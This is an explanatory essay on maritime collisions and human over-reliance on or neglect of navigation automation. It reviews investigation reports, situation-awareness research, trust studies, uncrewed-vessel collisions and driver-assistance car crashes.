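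Another team used a second radar, the SPS-67, in the combat information center, a room full of sensor displays. Defense News' newsletter *The Drift*, which goes through the Navy's internal investigation, explains that this radar was sending long pulses, an open-ocean setting that helps detect distant ships but blurs what is close. The switch for changing to short pulses did not work on the team's console, and the radar had probably not used short pulses all year.

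The SPS-67 radar could track 50 ships automatically, but the crew had turned that function off because they thought it caused faults. Navy Times (2019) reports that one sailor pressed a button about 1,000 times in an hour to follow four or five ships by hand.

The ACX Crystal was broadcasting its position, course and speed by AIS, but nobody on the destroyer used the data. Navy Times reports that the AIS laptop crashed constantly, so sailors avoided it. Defense News puts more blame on the supervisor of the surface team, who had an AIS display beside his console and apparently never compared it with the radar. The crew had usable information on board, although the radar screens were only partly right.

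The following timeline combines the Japanese report with the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The Wan Hai 266 was another container ship, on a roughly parallel course to the ACX Crystal but closer to the destroyer.

| Time | On the destroyer's bridge |
|---|---|
| 01:05 | Radar predicts that the destroyer will pass 1,500 yards ahead of the Wan Hai 266. The ACX Crystal's echo keeps dropping out, so there is no CPA for it |
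| 01:10 | An attempt to track the ACX Crystal, 11 miles away, fails |
| 01:17 | The officer of the deck tracks a ship she takes for the ACX Crystal. It is due to pass 1,500 yards to starboard |
| 01:20 | A junior officer sees the ACX Crystal and reports that it will cross their track |
| 01:22 | The junior officer recommends slowing down. The officer of the deck declines |
| 01:24 | The destroyer begins a ten-degree turn to starboard to follow its planned route |
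| 01:27 | The officer of the deck orders a turn to starboard, cancels it, and orders more speed and a turn to port. Nobody carries this out for about two minutes |

The Navy could not establish which ship she was tracking at 01:17, but the positions in the Japanese report suggest it was the Wan Hai 266. Extending both ships' courses from that minute puts the Wan Hai 266 about 1,500 yards away on the starboard side, which matches her figure. The ACX Crystal would have crossed ahead about 1,100 yards away and ended up to port. She probably had an accurate figure for the wrong ship, as a mate using a swapped track would.

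She did not notice when the ACX Crystal then turned to port. On their new courses the two ships would have passed about a third of a mile apart. The destroyer's own ten-degree turn reduced that distance to almost nothing. According to the Navy's account, the destroyer held a steady course of 190°, but the radar recording from the Wan Hai 266 shows the turn.

The combat information center could have corrected the officer of the deck, but the bridge and the center exchanged no information about other ships between 22:00 and the collision. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) attributes this partly to personal distrust, which led the officer to avoid talking to the center.

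### The Ice Rose and the Kazanets

On 23 September 2020 the cargo ship Ice Rose was heading north at 14 knots into the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, in thickening fog. Two Russian warships, the Urengoy and the Kazanets, were coming the other way about a mile apart in a channel marked by buoys. Neither was transmitting AIS. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Ice Rose & Kazanets* (2021) shows that both warships were on the Ice Rose's radar screen 11 minutes before the collision, and that neither the master nor the third officer had noticed them.

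The reason was probably a setting. A radar can draw a trail behind each echo to show where it has been, in this case over the last three minutes. The officers had chosen relative trails, and on that setting, as with relative vectors, a fixed buoy appears to move. The difference can be worked out from the ships' courses and speeds, taking 12 knots for the Kazanets:

| Echo | Movement with relative trails | Movement with true trails |
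|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 0.7 miles towards 189° | None |
| Kazanets | 1.2 miles towards 205° | 0.6 miles towards 224° |

With trails set to relative, the warship's trail was longer than a buoy's but pointed in nearly the same direction, and it lay among a line of buoys.

The choice was not careless, because relative trails let an officer see, without reading figures, which echoes have trails pointing at own ship. The third officer tracked only the echoes that looked threatening in this way, which kept the screen clear. He also saw no need for early alarms, and the alarm was set to sound only when a tracked ship was due to pass within 0.3 miles in less than a minute. As on the Helge Ingstad, the computer calculated whether an echo was dangerous only after someone had decided that it looked dangerous.

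At 09:38 the third officer switched to true trails, which cleared the old trails, and the warships began to stand out from the buoys. At 09:41 he tracked the Urengoy, which was crossing safely ahead. At 09:42 he tracked the Kazanets instead. Its closest point of approach was 0.02 miles, about 40 yards, and four minutes remained.

The master had been at the windows judging the visibility. He feared that a hard turn to starboard would take him into the warship, and the water on that side was shallow. He tried a few degrees to starboard, then a few to port, and the Kazanets hit his ship at 09:46. The Danish investigators had no authority to investigate a warship, so they could not find out what its crew were thinking.

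### Did the crews trust the equipment too much?

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue or miss what it omits, explains some of this. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck trusted a calculated distance of 1,500 yards over her colleague's report of what was visible from the bridge. The officers on the Ice Rose relied on the trails to choose which echoes to watch, and the trails did not make the Kazanets stand out in time.

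This explanation fits the Helge Ingstad collision less well. The absence of a speed vector may have contributed to the initial mistake, but no instrument identified the lights as a platform. In the last minutes, the officer was watching the lights through the window without checking the radar for details, so relying more on the equipment would have helped.

Complacency means checking too little because everything seems to be in order. Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who led the Navy's internal investigation, described a "culture of complacency" on the Fitzgerald, and the team in the combat information center told him they had had a quiet night. On the Ice Rose, the bridge recording captured someone remarking "Lovely day!" five minutes before the collision. But the same recording shows the third officer's cursor moving continuously around the radar screen, so he was checking and still missed the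 warships. To call a crew complacent, investigators need a standard for how often the crew should have checked that doesn't depend on the collision itself.

### Were they too busy, or too junior to object?

The Helge Ingstad's bridge crew had a high workload. Two pairs of people were handing over their duties, two trainees were practising, and the lookouts were taking turns to eat. This is probably why nobody investigated the lights between 03:45 and 03:53. Workload is a weaker explanation for the next eight minutes, because the new officer had finished the handover by then and had time to ask about the three northbound ships.

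On the Fitzgerald, one sailor was pressing buttons all night while a senior officer in the same room was probably doing paperwork. The crew had been up since early morning, and the Navy listed fatigue among its findings. Workload and fatigue make people more likely to miss something, but do not determine which mistake they make.

Reluctance to challenge a senior officer matters only if a junior has the better picture. The King Arthur's chief officer had it and stayed silent, but reluctance explains these three collisions poorly. The Fitzgerald's junior officer spoke up, twice by the Navy's account, and was overruled. The Helge Ingstad's helmsman kept quiet because he or she assumed the officers already knew. The Ice Rose's third officer fell silent only after reporting the danger.

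The Navy found that members of the Fitzgerald's watch teams had noticed mistakes but did not press their concerns. Speaking up once may not be enough when the senior officer has already reached a conclusion.

### Three levels of awareness

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out what became the standard model of situation awareness. It has three levels, and each collision failed mainly at a different one:

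| Level | What the person must do | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Notice the object | Ice Rose: nobody noticed the echoes among the buoys |
| 2. Comprehension | Understand what it is | Helge Ingstad: everyone saw the lights, and most took them for something fixed |
| 3. Projection | Predict what it will do | Fitzgerald: the officer expected the ship to pass 1,500 yards away |

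The Fitzgerald's classification is debatable, because the wrong prediction probably came from a level 2 mistake about which ship the figure belonged to.

The levels are useful because they separate failures that need different remedies. A sharper lookout might have saved the Ice Rose, but several people on the Helge Ingstad were already looking straight at the tanker. The levels do not explain why a failure happened. Endsley's model accounts for that with other factors, including expectations, workload and display design.

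### The objection from hindsight

The Navy's report on the John S. McCain collision gives "loss of situational awareness" as the first cause. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Margareta Lützhöft, a former ship's officer who studies bridge automation, object to such explanations in *Correspondence, Cognition and Sensemaking* (2004). They argue that investigators reach them by comparing what the crew knew with what turned out to matter.

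Only the collision shows which facts those were. Before it, the lights at Sture were one of many things around the frigate. Saying that the crew "lost" awareness of the tanker therefore just repeats, in psychological language, that they did not know they were about to hit it. Dekker also points out that people who lose one picture always have another in its place. Investigators should explain why that other picture made sense at the time. In the same year, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a similar complaint about the term "complacency".

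The Danish investigators took much the same view of the Ice Rose. They wrote that judging the officers in hindsight would reveal little about the difficulties the officers faced, and instead examined the radar settings and the layout of the bridge. The Norwegian report uses the disputed term, but partly meets the objection by identifying what the frigate's crew believed. It describes them as having a "firmly lodged situational awareness" that the object was stationary.

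Endsley replied in 2015 that critics had misread the model. Researchers can measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking people what is around them. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Endsley also argued that investigators who find poor awareness should go on to find out what caused it.

These collisions support Endsley's view that knowing the situation is separate from acting well on it. Some crews were aware of the danger and still collided, so "loss of awareness" cannot be just another name for the accident. The ACX Crystal's officer saw the Fitzgerald three miles away, noticed that its bearing was not changing and flashed a lamp at it, but he held his course for too long because he expected the destroyer to give way. By the Russian account, the Kazanets's crew had also identified the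 Ice Rose as dangerous five minutes before the collision.

Researchers can pause a simulator to question the crew, but nobody did this on the bridge of the Helge Ingstad at 03:55. Accident investigators have to infer awareness from recordings and from what people remember after learning the outcome. Endsley's reply therefore supports the simulator studies much better than it supports using the phrase in an accident report.

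### What does expectation predict?

Most of these explanations involve people missing information, because a busy or complacent officer does not look or a junior does not speak up. If that were the whole problem, we would expect the officer to correct the mistake once the information arrived.

If expectation is the cause, people can receive the information and still fit it to what they already believe. On the Helge Ingstad, the officer heard the pilot's warning and answered it. But the officer already thought that three ships to port might need more room and that a "platform" to starboard ruled out turning that way. The warning fitted this picture, so the officer did not revise it. Missing information cannot explain this exchange, and neither can automation bias, because the warning did not conflict with any instrument the officer was following.

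The Fitzgerald is a weaker example. Its officer of the deck also kept her belief after hearing a correct report, but she had a radar figure to justify it, so either expectation or automation bias could explain why she kept it. Expectation does not explain why the Ice Rose's officers discovered the other ship late. They accepted that there was a danger as soon as the radar showed them a closest point of approach, which suggests that they had not seen the ship until then.

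The tanker's lights were misleading in themselves, so the handover conversation on the Helge Ingstad was not the only source of the mistake. The starboard lookout, who came back at 03:59 and had taken no part in the conversation, thought the lights came from a quay or something similar. The helmsman, who had also taken no part, recognised the tanker. The handover probably did most of its harm by convincing the watch that the object needed no tracking.

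So a warning has to contradict the specific mistaken belief. The pilot and the traffic centre told the frigate to turn, and warned that it was getting very close and, finally, that there would be a collision. But nobody told its officer that the lights to starboard belonged to the ship that was calling the frigate.

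## How strong is the evidence for over-reliance?

Accident reports are good evidence that some officers trusted a correct display too far, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because nobody writes a report when an officer relies on a plotter and passes safely. MAIB's *collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026) mentions 283 reported collisions involving fishing vessels from 2014 to 2023. Nobody appears to keep a matching count of the times ships passed fishing vessels safely.

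A high share of reliance among accidents means little without that second count. Suppose ships meet 100,000 times. In 90,000 meetings the officer relies on the plotter alone, and nine end in collision. In the other 10,000 the officer also takes compass bearings, and one ends in collision. The risk is one in 10,000 either way, but nine of the ten accident reports would describe an officer who relied on the plotter alone. If taking bearings halved the risk, that share would be about 95% instead of 90%, and a few dozen reports would be too few to detect the difference.

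Investigators also have to judge what caused each accident, and they often infer what an officer believed mainly from what the officer did. MAIB, for example, called the master of the P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci over-confident in his plotter because he accepted a two-cable pass. But he could also have accepted that pass knowing the plotter's limits and choosing to take the risk.

### Three collisions with other causes

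Investigators reported in 2026 on three collisions in which working equipment had detected the other vessel in good time. Over-reliance was not the main cause of any of them.

On 19 July 2024, the bulk carrier Yangze 7 ran over the towing vessel Miss Peggy from behind in the Houston Ship Channel, in daylight and good visibility. One of the towboat's five crew died. The pilot directing the bulk carrier had spent 39 minutes on a personal phone call with another pilot, who was also directing a ship. The call ended 2 minutes and 16 seconds before the collision, according to NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026). By then the towboat was so close that the bulk carrier's bow hid it.

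In the collision described in NTSB's *Collision Between Bulk Carrier Yangze 7 and Towing Vessel Miss Peggy* (2026), the bulk carrier's pilot may have relied too much on the small screen of his portable navigation computer, since he sat where he could not see the ship's own radar or electronic chart. The computer had received the towboat's AIS signal, but nobody knows whether he was looking at the screen. The computer did not save its display settings, investigators found no radar or chart images on the ship's voyage recorder, and the pilot declined to be interviewed. The towboat's captain had the bulk carrier on his electronic chart for the whole trip but did not notice it, probably because he expected any ship that wanted to overtake him to call first.

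The 274-metre tanker Apache sank the 9.9-metre trawler Serinah in the Firth of Clyde on 25 April 2024. All three of the trawler's crew survived. The trawler was visible on the tanker's radar 32 minutes before the collision, at a range of 4.4 miles, and the officers could also see it from the bridge. The second officer did not select it for radar tracking until 38 seconds before impact. An alarm sounded at once, but the radar predicted that the vessels would be 0.3 miles apart at their closest, more than a minute later.

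Those figures were wrong, as one would expect when a computer has only just begun to track a turning target. They did no harm, because the officers had already held their course for half an hour without them. The master was used to fishing vessels that came very close and then turned away, and the second officer did not think this one would try to cross the bow. The master also felt hemmed in by land, although he had about four miles of navigable water on each side. According to MAIB, the tanker failed to act because of these assumptions. On the trawler, a deckhand with no formal navigational training expected the tanker to keep clear, as the rules required.

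In the third collision, the freight ferry Commodore Goodwill hit the fishing vessel L'Ecume II off Jersey on a clear night on 8 December 2022, killing all three of the fishing vessel's crew. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Commodore Goodwill v L'Ecume II* (2026) describes a bridge organised around arriving in port. The officer had sent his lookout to breakfast while it was still dark, which was normal practice on the ship. When the lookout returned, he saw on one radar that the closest point of approach was zero, but he did not interrupt the officer, who was on the telephone. The officer then sent him out to uncover the docking controls, which he had to do facing backwards.

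Fatigue was the other concern. The ferry's two second officers were working eight hours on and eight off, so any 24 hours that began with a watch included only eight hours of rest, below the international minimum of ten. Both officers said they felt more rested than on their previous pattern. The investigators nevertheless found that the crew were 5.3 times more likely to have a lapse in attention (Davies, 2026, *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*). That figure describes a risk and doesn't show that a lapse occurred. The officer was watching the fishing vessel from the bridge for much of the approach, so if tiredness mattered, it probably affected his judgement more than his ability to notice the other vessel.

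Criminal proceedings can also limit this kind of evidence. A witness in a safety investigation who may face trial has reason to be careful about admitting what he did not check. A Jersey court jailed the ferry's officer for 20 months, and the island's law barred the investigators from publishing until the case ended, three and a half years after the collision.

### How many accidents involve poor awareness?

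Researchers have tried to avoid relying on single cases by counting causes across many accident reports. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues) cites two of the best-known results. In 2002, Grech, Horberry and Smith linked 71% of human errors in maritime accident reports to problems of situation awareness. In 2016, Stratmann and Boll linked 50% of all accidents to such problems.

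The first percentage is a share of errors and the second a share of accidents, so both could be true of the same set of reports. For example, if five of ten accidents each involved five awareness errors and the other five each involved two other errors, 25 of the 35 errors (71%) would concern awareness, but only half the accidents would. Listing many small errors by the same confused crew raises the first percentage without changing the second.

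Neither percentage measures over-reliance, because situation awareness is a much wider category. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Houston collision as a "loss of situation awareness", so any count would include it. The tanker's officers wrongly predicted what the trawler would do, which is a failure of projection, the third of Endsley's three levels. The ferry's officer thought L'Ecume II was fishing when it was on its way to the fishing grounds, which is a failure of comprehension. A researcher could reasonably put all three accidents under situation awareness, although nobody trusted a display too far in any of them.

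The counts also overrepresent errors that are easy to describe afterwards. Most analyses of accident reports find that failures of perception, the first level, are the most common. Müller-Plath and colleagues suspect that the method produces this pattern. A witness can tell an investigator that he did not see a ship, but hardly anyone can report that he failed to project its movement.

### Reliance and over-reliance

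An experiment can avoid these problems because the researcher knows the right answer and sees every decision, including the good ones. It still has to measure the right thing. Suppose a collision-avoidance aid gives advice in 100 encounters and is right in 80 of them. Two officers each follow the advice 80 times:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 80 | 60 |
| Rejects correct advice | 0 | 20 |
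| Follows wrong advice | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 20 | 0 |

Two officers can rely on an aid to the same extent even if one makes no mistakes and the other makes 40. If half of the second officer's mistakes come from over-reliance and half from under-use, advising that officer to trust the aid less, or more, would not help much. Researchers can tell the two officers apart only if the aid is sometimes wrong and they count responses to good and bad advice separately.

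The maritime study that comes closest is *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), which reports two experiments with imperfect aids that recommended which way to turn. In the first, the recommendation was based only on safety and was the turn that left the greatest distance from the other ship. In the second, it was also based on efficiency and the rules of the road. Participants relied on the aid heavily but not totally in both experiments.

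The participants most readily followed advice that agreed with the rules, even where it left less distance between the ships. This effect was strongest in the second experiment, when the rules were part of the aid's own method. The participants had their own standard for judging the aid's advice, so they did not simply obey it. However, that standard was a rule about which way to turn, not an estimate of how far apart the ships would pass.

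Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the other ship does. Suppose two ships are meeting on opposite courses and will pass 0.2 miles apart, starboard side to starboard side. A turn shifts a ship 0.3 miles sideways before they meet. The passing distances are then:

| Own ship turns to | Other ship holds its course | Other ship turns to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 0.5 miles | 0.2 miles |
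| Starboard | 0.1 miles | 0.4 miles |

An aid that assumes the other ship will hold its course would recommend turning to port. But the Collision Regulations tell ships meeting nearly head-on in clear weather to turn to starboard, and if the other officer obeys them, the turn to port won't widen the gap between the ships. Calamai turned the Andrea Doria to port in 1956 to widen such a gap. If the researcher scored only the distance from a ship on a steady course, a participant who rejected the aid's turn to port would appear to ignore good advice, although a real officer might be right to reject it.

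### What automation does to awareness

Müller-Plath and colleagues asked whether people know less about their surroundings when the ship steers itself. They tested 16 students in Berlin, none with a boating licence, on a simulated 75-metre coaster in a Danish fjord. Each student sailed one route by hand and another on autopilot. Half also had a heavier load of side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang and repeating it a minute later.

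The researchers tested each student's awareness three times on each route, using Endsley's technique of freezing the simulator. Students on autopilot scored lower than students steering by hand, and those with more side tasks scored lower than those with fewer. The two effects added up, so busy students on autopilot scored lowest. The results did not support the idea, which the researchers had considered, that automation might offset a heavy workload by taking over some of the work.

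The autopilot's overall effect is statistically convincing, with a p-value of 0.0008 (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect). Some of the more detailed results are weaker. The researchers ran three tests on each of ten scores, 30 in all, and did not state a correction for the number of tests. For example, students on autopilot were worse at counting nearby ships, but the p-value was 0.029, and a result like that could easily occur by chance among 30 tests.

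The largest drop was in projection, the level that accident reports seldom mention. The two projection questions were about how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would change course there. A person needs to know both when steering by hand but not on autopilot, so some of the students may have sensibly stopped keeping track. The students did slightly better on autopilot at a control question about buildings on the shore, which suggests that their attention had shifted rather than faded. Neither projection question covered where another ship was going, which an officer needs to predict to avoid a collision.

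The autopilot worked throughout, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would follow it into danger. It is evidence that people who are not steering know less about what comes next, which is a step towards over-reliance. A watchkeeper in that state would probably be slower to notice an error like the Royal Majesty's. The researchers say their earlier work found no systematic differences between students and professional officers, but they want to repeat the experiment with experts and more participants.

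### Does stated trust predict what people do?

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, because a questionnaire is much easier to arrange than staging a convincing system failure. The answers are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Wickens and colleagues recorded both and found that participants' stated trust in the aid did not reliably predict how much they depended on it.

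This limits what can be learned from *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 26 people with varying experience at sea rated their trust in an autonomous ship as it dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust rose gradually while the voyage was routine, fell sharply when the ship chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end.

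Participants trusted the ship more when it followed the rules and turned at what seemed the right time. They trusted it less when it turned at the last minute, which is reasonable, but also when it turned very early. The Collision Regulations call for action in ample time, and an early turn usually leaves more room to correct a mistake. The ratings therefore seem to partly measure how closely the ship behaved like a seafarer, and a ship could lose trust by being more cautious than its supervisor. The study does not show that less trusting supervisors would have taken control, or that more trusting ones would have missed a fault.

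In *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Baldvinsson used a simulator to study how seven experienced navigators at Tromsø in Norway responded to another vessel that did not behave as they expected. Baldvinsson recorded their manoeuvres and eye movements, asked them to rate their workload and interviewed them afterwards. All seven thought the other vessel was breaking the rules, and their trust in it was low. They also changed how they manoeuvred from one scenario to the next, so this study provides some behavioural data alongside their stated distrust.

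But these navigators were judging a stranger's ship, and they had no machine assessment to accept or reject. The sample is also very small, with only seven navigators. Baldvinsson found that navigators who reported more effort spent less time actively manoeuvring (correlation −0.54, p = 0.045). A correlation of that size would not be significant with seven data points. The p-value fits about 14, so the analysis apparently counts each navigator more than once, although runs by the same person are not independent.

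The newest of these studies, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), is an opinion survey of seafarers and nautical students, conducted through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or watch officers. Participants looked at still pictures of close encounters and wrote down what they would do, then saw the pictures again with AI "maritime assistant" recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance.

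Respondents neither distrusted the assistant nor strongly endorsed it, typically choosing the middle of a five-point scale when rating positive statements about its trustworthiness. Their average trust was almost the same in a simple encounter and in a crowded, ambiguous one. Most disagreed that seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

Most respondents had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and they had already reached the expected answer by themselves. That last answer is therefore not evidence of professional independence or stubbornness. Nearly all the decisions fell in the first row of the table, where officers A and B are hardest to tell apart.

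The written comments reveal more about what seafarers fear. One respondent worried that with such an assistant the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself", and others expected junior officers to lose the ability to judge traffic. Several mentioned bad sensor data and GPS spoofing. The respondents know the job, but these comments are predictions about other people's behaviour. The respondents may also be unusually interested in the subject, since 100 of those who opened the survey did not complete it.

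### When officers ignore a correct warning

The officer's mistake on the Commodore Goodwill was almost the opposite of over-reliance. About ten minutes before the collision, he selected L'Ecume II on his radar, which showed a closest point of approach (CPA) of less than 0.1 miles and a collision warning. He turned seven degrees to starboard but did not check how this changed the CPA. The Bahamas Maritime Authority found that he followed the other vessel "by eye" and did not use the automatic plotter or the electronic bearing line.

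Two minutes before the collision, the radar showed a closest point of approach of 0.06 miles, about 110 metres, which was less than the ferry's length. The officer had assumed the vessels would pass 0.2 miles apart and had been comfortable with that. He decided they were now too close and made another small turn to starboard. About half a minute later, the fishing vessel turned to port, towards the ferry's new course. The radar had given him enough warning to make a large turn while there was still plenty of room.

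The officer on watch had a reason for not listening to the alarm. At least one of the ferry's two radars had had an active alarm for the whole 43 minutes since he took over, partly because the ship was outside the narrow track set for the voyage, and the crew had muted the sound. He could still have seen the danger by reading the figures beside the warning.

The ferry case is also a small real-life example of the gap between what people say and what they do. The master's written orders required a closest point of approach of at least one mile, and he told investigators that he expected a call whenever an officer could not keep to it, but he rarely got one. The officer regarded half a mile as enough for smaller vessels, and earlier in the same watch the ferry had passed between two vessels at about half a mile from each. A survey of the bridge team about safe distances might have recorded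 the one-mile rule rather than the distances they actually kept, which the radar recording shows.

Other crews neglected good information as well. The Helge Ingstad's officers never set their radar to track the tanker's echo, and nobody on the Fitzgerald used the AIS signal from the ship it hit. Under-use is probably harder to find in accident reports than over-reliance, because an officer who trusted a wrong figure can usually say which one, while an officer who ignored a correct figure may not remember it was there. Investigators then depend on screen images saved by the ship's recorder, which the Commodore Goodwill's kept and the Yangze 7's did not.

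## Do people supervising AI systems make the same errors?

The supervisor of an uncrewed vessel has the job most like a watchkeeper's, but does it from another boat or from shore. Investigators have examined at least three collisions involving these vessels since August 2024. In the two they have explained, the vessel's software was not assessing traffic and no person was keeping a proper lookout for it, so the collisions were failures of supervision rather than cases of software misjudging the other boat.

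### VICAR 602

On 7 August 2024 the VICAR 602, a 16-foot autonomous craft being tested on the Patapsco River in Baltimore, hit a 27-foot rowing scull from a local club. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the rower jumped into the river just before the impact, which wrecked the scull.

The craft had a collision-avoidance system, but the testers had switched it off because it would have reacted to the boat they were watching from. That left the people in the boat to keep a lookout. There were now two of them instead of three, and the US Coast Guard found that both had looked away. A sculler faces the stern, so the rower was badly placed to keep a lookout instead.

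The testers knew which mode the craft was in. Like the crews who silenced the alarms on their electronic charts, they switched off a safeguard because it reacted to harmless things. This may have been hard to avoid with the observers' boat so close, but it left the rower with no protection except two people's attention.

Losing one of three observers can matter more than it seems. If each observer looks away a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three will be looking away 0.1% of the time. With only two observers, this rises tenfold to 1%. But people in a small boat tend to look at the same thing, such as a laptop or a passing ship, so the third observer would have added less protection than in this calculation, unless that person had no other task.

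### The research craft on Lake Erie

Three days later, at about 19:12 on 10 August, a 45-foot motor boat ran over a research craft belonging to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, about five miles off Monroe, Michigan. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck and jammed the craft in one of the boat's propellers. He had minor injuries, and the craft was a total loss. The two vessels were still joined when they were towed ashore (NOAA, 2024).

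The NTSB published its report, MIR-26-32, in October 2026. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48, was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. A pilot was monitoring it from home with its navigation cameras off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The software could not assess or avoid other vessels, and the craft could not sound a warning.

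The craft's hold mode apparently worked as designed. It controlled the craft's distance from its waypoints, and that distance could have looked normal until impact. The NTSB called the pilot's monitoring passive and found it insufficient for an area with regular recreational traffic. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the investigators concluded the craft effectively had no proper lookout.

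Closer monitoring might have given the pilot time to act. The motor boat was doing about 20 knots, so it covered a mile every three minutes. In that time, a craft moving at one knot travels more than 90 metres, which is more than enough to clear a boat's path. But a pilot who checked a camera every five minutes could have missed the whole approach, and cameras mounted so close to the water might not have shown a boat a mile away in three-foot waves.

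The boat's operator had six decades of boating experience but little chance of seeing the craft, because only about a foot of its hull stood above the water. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that his radar mast was folded down and he was not monitoring a chart plotter. Radar might not have helped, since the craft's fibreglass hull would have returned a weak echo. According to The Maritime Executive's account of the findings, AIS would have revealed the craft, but Schuler's account says the AIS sets typical of local recreational boats would probably not have detected it.

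If the pilot assumed that a craft holding its own position needed no lookout, he over-relied on the automation by trusting it with a task outside its scope. The published accounts don't report what he believed. He may have been following his laboratory's usual practice, in which case the mistake was the laboratory's.

NOAA's pilot received no situational assessment, but people supervising more capable craft could make the same errors that watchkeepers make with radar. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) announced uncrewed vessels for the Great Lakes with radar, cameras and collision-avoidance AI, monitored by people around the clock. The supervisor of one of these vessels receives a situational assessment and has to decide whether to believe it.

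### Iceni Legend and X18

The third collision could be a closer match, but its causes are not yet public. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the 4.58-metre uncrewed vessel X18 collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 miles off the English coast. The Iceni Legend was taking people to a wind turbine, and X18 was doing an underwater survey. Nobody was hurt. The Iceni Legend returned to port taking on water at the bow. X18 sank, and its wreck is still on the seabed.

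MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives these facts but no findings on the cause. The investigation is complete, but MAIB still has to send a draft report to those involved for comment. The investigation looked at whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. The interim report does not describe how anyone was supervising X18 or whether its software could detect traffic. The sun was nearly 40 degrees above the horizon when and where the vessels collided, although the report records clear skies and a sun "low in the sky", which might suggest glare.

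Three collisions cannot give an accident rate without the number of hours that vessels using autonomous technology spent near other traffic. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that local Coast Guard captains have received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024, which suggests a small number of operations.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

The clearest official findings of over-reliance on an automated system come from investigations of car crashes. In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that over-reliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving mode. BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver must watch the road for hazards.

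The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford of the same model hit two stationary cars. The crashes killed three people. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

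An attentive driver could have avoided the stopped Honda. A witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to get around it, then saw in her mirror that another vehicle had hit it. The Ford's driver was probably looking at the car's navigation screen, a distraction the NTSB attributed to over-reliance on the automation.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence. The NTSB also cited over-reliance there, but the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. Any of these could cause a crash in a car without driver assistance.

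Like MAIB's view of the P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci's master, even the finding of over-reliance in the San Antonio crash is an inference about what the driver was thinking. The car's data show that BlueCruise was on, and the driver's behaviour fits the finding, but the crash alone cannot prove it because drivers also look at navigation screens without automation. Researchers would have to compare how long the same drivers look away with the system on and off to measure its effect.

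The cars also had a system for detecting distracted drivers. NTSB found that it "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", as quoted in Collision Repair Mag, and it did not detect glances away from the road. Drivers who get no warning may assume they are paying enough attention, much as a ship's officer may assume the water is deep because the electronic chart gives no alarm. Shepardson of Reuters reported from NTSB's hearing that drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

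Another US investigation concerns five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 others. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the road safety regulator NHTSA is examining openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars. NHTSA has only opened the investigation and has made no finding yet about the software or the drivers.

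The rarity of stopped cars in fast lanes may partly explain the drivers' trust. Someone who uses such a system every day could go for months without meeting one. The driver learns from experience that the system handles bends, slower traffic and lane markings well, but this is little evidence about how it handles a stopped car. The Royal Majesty's officers had similarly good reasons to trust a position display that had been right on earlier voyages.

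### A driver who overrode the software

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators need the machine's own records. A Tesla left a residential road and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software turned on, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). The car's data showed that he had engaged it but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the car was going more than 70 miles per hour when it crashed.

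These accounts are compatible if the driver did not realise that the pedal overrode the software. That would be mode confusion, similar to the Manawanui's officer calling for more power while the autopilot controlled the thrusters. But he could have pressed the wrong pedal, or pressed the right one for some other reason. NTSB's preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. Without the data, a researcher counting crashes from police reports would probably have blamed the automation.

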